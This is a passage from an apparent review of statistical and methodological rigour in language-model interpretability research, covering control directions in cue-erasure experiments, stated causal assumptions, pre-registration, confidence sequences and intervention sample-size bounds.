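| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.00 | The scrambled direction reproduced most of the effect |
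| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.05 | Replacing passed the test |

The strongest case was Llama-3.2-3B. Its cue direction had an R² of 0.95, and erasing it had a larger effect than erasing the random direction in all three repetitions of the test, each with different random controls. But erasing the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the cue direction's effect, so the result failed.

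Eftekharizadeh concludes that the random direction alone would not have led anyone to reject this result. That is true if the test is only whether the cue direction had the larger effect. But the study's own rule requires the random direction to reproduce less than half of the effect, and the result met that requirement in only one of the three repetitions.

The size of the edits does not explain why the scrambled direction did so well. All the directions had a length of 1, but erasing different directions can still change an activation by different amounts. For example, erasing (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) changes it by 3, whereas erasing (0.6, 0.8) changes it by 5. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the edits and found that those along the scrambled direction were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those along the cue direction.

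However, the scrambled control may be too strict. Scrambling the labels changes how the procedure combines the differences between activations, but those differences still come from changing the cue. With at most seven options and an R² of 0.95, nearly all of their variation lies within about six dimensions. A direction fitted to them will probably lie mostly within those dimensions, whatever the labels, and so contain some information about the cue.

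The edit sizes support this suspicion. In Llama-3.2-1B, swapping the cue typically changed the activations 36 to 39 per cent as much along the scrambled direction as along the cue direction, compared with about 8 per cent along the random one. An effect clearly larger than that of the scrambled direction is therefore good evidence of dependence on the particular options named, but an effect that is not clearly larger may still come from information about the cue. Another useful control would be a direction fitted in the same way to an irrelevant change, such as a change in the name of a town mentioned in the prompt.

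Llama-3.2-1B was the only model to pass, and only when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component instead of erasing it. The scrambled direction reproduced 16 to 23 per cent of the effect, and the random one at most 4 per cent. But the edit along the cue direction was nearly three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the one along the random direction.

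If effects are proportional to the size of the edit, the scrambled direction should have had 36 to 39 per cent of the cue direction's effect. Its effect was smaller than that, so size would explain only part of the difference. If effects grow with the square of the size, it should have had only about 14 per cent, and size could explain the whole difference. The imbalance is hard to avoid with this kind of edit, because activations change a lot along a good cue direction when the cue changes.

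Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the unequal edits, and changed neither the edits nor the criteria afterwards. The result also can't show whether the model responded to the option the expert named or to the expert's agreement with the answer.

Results from the same model show why the final data had to be separate from the trial data. In the trial run, erasing the model's cue direction had an effect of 0.18 per cent, and the interval excluded zero. In the final test, the effect was slightly negative and the interval included zero. A researcher who had stopped after the trial run would have reported an effect that the final test did not reproduce.

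### Reporting what remains

When a result fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the claim is "not established" for the pathway tested. These failures are only weak evidence against the claim, because the tests could easily have missed a real effect. Each edit changed one token's activation at layer 2 or 3, but the cue stayed in the prompt, so later tokens could still attend to it directly. Each edit also used the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, which is likely to be near the input and may not be where the model uses the information. The model might also represent the cue non-linearly or spread it over several tokens.

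A positive control would make a negative result more informative. For example, a researcher could train a model to name the cue in its explanations and check whether the same edits change what it names. If they don't, the test is too insensitive for a negative result in other models to count against the claim.

Readers also need to know which tests a researcher planned and which came later. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis to show this. A test is "pre-registered" if its thresholds were on record before the run. Other labels mark pilots, exploratory work, and later analyses whose rule was written down before the result was known. One pre-registered test found a gain of 6.4 points against a threshold of 8.25, and the paper lists the outcome as unclear.

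*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) classifies every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention failed its own validity check, and it then doesn't count as evidence for or against the claim. The paper also specified in advance seven results that would refute particular claims, and two of them occurred. The code release includes the dated plan, so readers can check that the predictions were made before the results.

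### How often do papers state their assumptions?

Even a well-planned test supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. For example, a researcher who uses activation patching usually assumes that the patch does not work through a normally inactive pathway. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu call such assumptions "identification assumptions" because, if they hold, the evidence fits only one explanation. In *Position*, their 2026 paper on causal claims in interpretability, they checked how often researchers state these assumptions.

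One person first assessed ten prominent papers using their main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Two people then independently assessed 30 papers, chosen to cover the main methods, using their titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on identification assumptions in any of the 30.

The assessors also looked for papers that used a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needs. They found 19 such papers among the 30 if disagreements were settled in the paper's favour, and 26 if they were settled against it. They agreed on this question for 77 per cent of the papers. They agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57 per cent, not much better than chance.

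The count of zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because an abstract would rarely show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The ten papers assessed from their main texts are better evidence, but Lin and Liu did not choose them at random and do not claim they represent the field.

Researchers can also test an assumption without devoting a section of the paper to it. In their study of GPT-2, Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported combinations of heads for which it failed the test. The audit nevertheless records no test in the study that could have counted against their assumptions.

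Lin and Liu propose that papers state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, say what would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check them for real content. Still, if Eftekharizadeh had listed the assumption that scrambling the labels removes information about the cue, readers would have found it easier to question.

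### Checking the results early

Fixing the sample size in advance can waste effort if the answer is clear long before the end. But an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. When there is no effect, someone who checks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will still report one about 14 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

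In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes that interpretability researchers use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with at least a 95 per cent probability that every interval is correct. Researchers can then check their results as often as they like and stop at any time.

The simplest version divides the permitted error among all the possible checks. If every score is between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval for the average of *n* scores extends on either side by

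√(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

where *δ* is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. For a confidence sequence, the researcher replaces *δ* with a smaller value at each check:

*δₙ* = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²)

These values add up to *δ*, however long the experiment continues. After 2,000 tests, the ordinary interval extends 0.030 on either side, and the confidence sequence extends 0.070.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to show that patching a circuit restores more than 90 per cent of a model's normal behaviour on average. An imaginary gambler bets that the average is higher than 0.90. If it isn't, the gambler can't expect to make money, and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever having 20 times the starting capital. The researcher can therefore accept the claim if the capital reaches that level. If the gambler always stakes half the capital on each unit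 of difference, a perfect score of 1 multiplies the capital by

1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.90) = 1.05

and 62 perfect scores in a row are enough, since 1.05 to the power of 62 is just over 20.

Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 tests to show that patching restored at least 90 per cent of the behaviour, while the simpler method needed 1,875. In 500 simulated experiments on another network, with a check after every ten tests, the betting intervals were correct 96.6 per cent of the time, slightly above the guaranteed 95 per cent.

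Researchers may also want to use more often the kinds of intervention that seem most likely to reveal a failure. Asiaee allows this by giving those interventions less weight, so that the average still describes the original mixture. But in a comparison of five runs each, this method needed a higher median number of tests than ordinary random sampling, both to confirm high scores and to expose low ones.

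A confidence sequence can be precise but measure agreement under the wrong interventions. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified network matched the original 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Researchers therefore have to say which interventions their claim covers. The method also does not choose between explanations that fit equally well; Asiaee describes it as solving a problem of estimation, not of identification. For example, a circuit of only three heads also passed the 90 per cent threshold, after 110 tests.

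A researcher who tests many components also has to allow for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate equally among the tests. If the total is 0.05, testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small leaves about 0.00035 for each.

### What does this rigour cost?

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate the minimum number of interventions needed to confirm a claim. If *α* is the permitted chance of accepting a false claim, a method that is sure to confirm a true one needs on average at least

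ln(1/*α*) / *D*

interventions. Here *D* is the average amount of information each intervention provides for telling the network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If *α* is 0.05 and *D* is 0.01, the minimum is about 300. If *D* is zero, the interventions can't distinguish the two networks, and no number of them will be enough.

For claims about circuits, *D* shrinks with the square of the distance from the threshold. A claim that some pair of heads transfers the answer in more than 90 per cent of trials would therefore take about four times as many interventions to confirm if the true figure were 92 per cent instead of 94. For 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues predicted how many interventions each would need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and the number of interventions was within the predicted range for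 89 per cent of these. Such calculations can help a researcher decide whether a test is feasible before starting.

The procedure is also practical for larger models. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied how five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters make sign errors in mathematics. They developed their methods on 1,000 cases and tested them on 2,253 new ones, and they fixed their criteria for success before scoring the new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

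In Llama-3.3-70B, removing one direction reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in new calculus problems. In Phi-4, the same kind of edit reversed almost none, although the layers that wrote the sign were just as easy to locate. Agarwal and colleagues had made separate predictions for each model, so they could not quietly leave out Phi-4 when its result did not fit.

Strict rules can also prevent researchers from learning something useful. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters failed a strict test of whether it could do the tasks, so the researchers did not run one planned stage of causal experiments. This was reasonable, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability that a model lacks. But if the threshold was slightly too high, that small error kept them from running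 a whole stage of the study.

Eftekharizadeh had a similar problem with the written explanations. They were the planned primary outcome, but the edits were so small that the text hardly ever changed. In the first repetition with Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons came out at exactly zero. Stronger edits might have had an effect, but the rules did not allow Eftekharizadeh to keep increasing the strength until the text changed. The study therefore provides little evidence about what the models would have written. A follow-up could choose a suitable strength on development data, then test it on new questions.

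*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that numerical thresholds are worth the effort because a claim that misses one has failed, and a researcher cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim. The paper credits such failures with three of its most useful results. But this works only if a false claim would probably miss the threshold, and Eftekharizadeh's limit of 0.10 shows that fixing a number in advance does not guarantee that.

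Exploratory work should not have to follow the whole procedure. Wang and colleagues discovered GPT-2's backup heads by following up an unexpected result, which they might have recorded only as a failed prediction if they had been following a strict plan. Exploration also takes much less work, and most ideas about a network's mechanism probably don't justify hundreds of controlled interventions until there is some sign that they are right.

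The researcher should, however, set some data aside before exploring. This is easy when prompts can be generated quickly, but can be difficult when the relevant cases are rare. Agarwal and colleagues had to give one model 4,050 determinant problems to collect enough sign errors. A researcher who has already used all such cases to form a hypothesis needs to collect new ones to test it properly.
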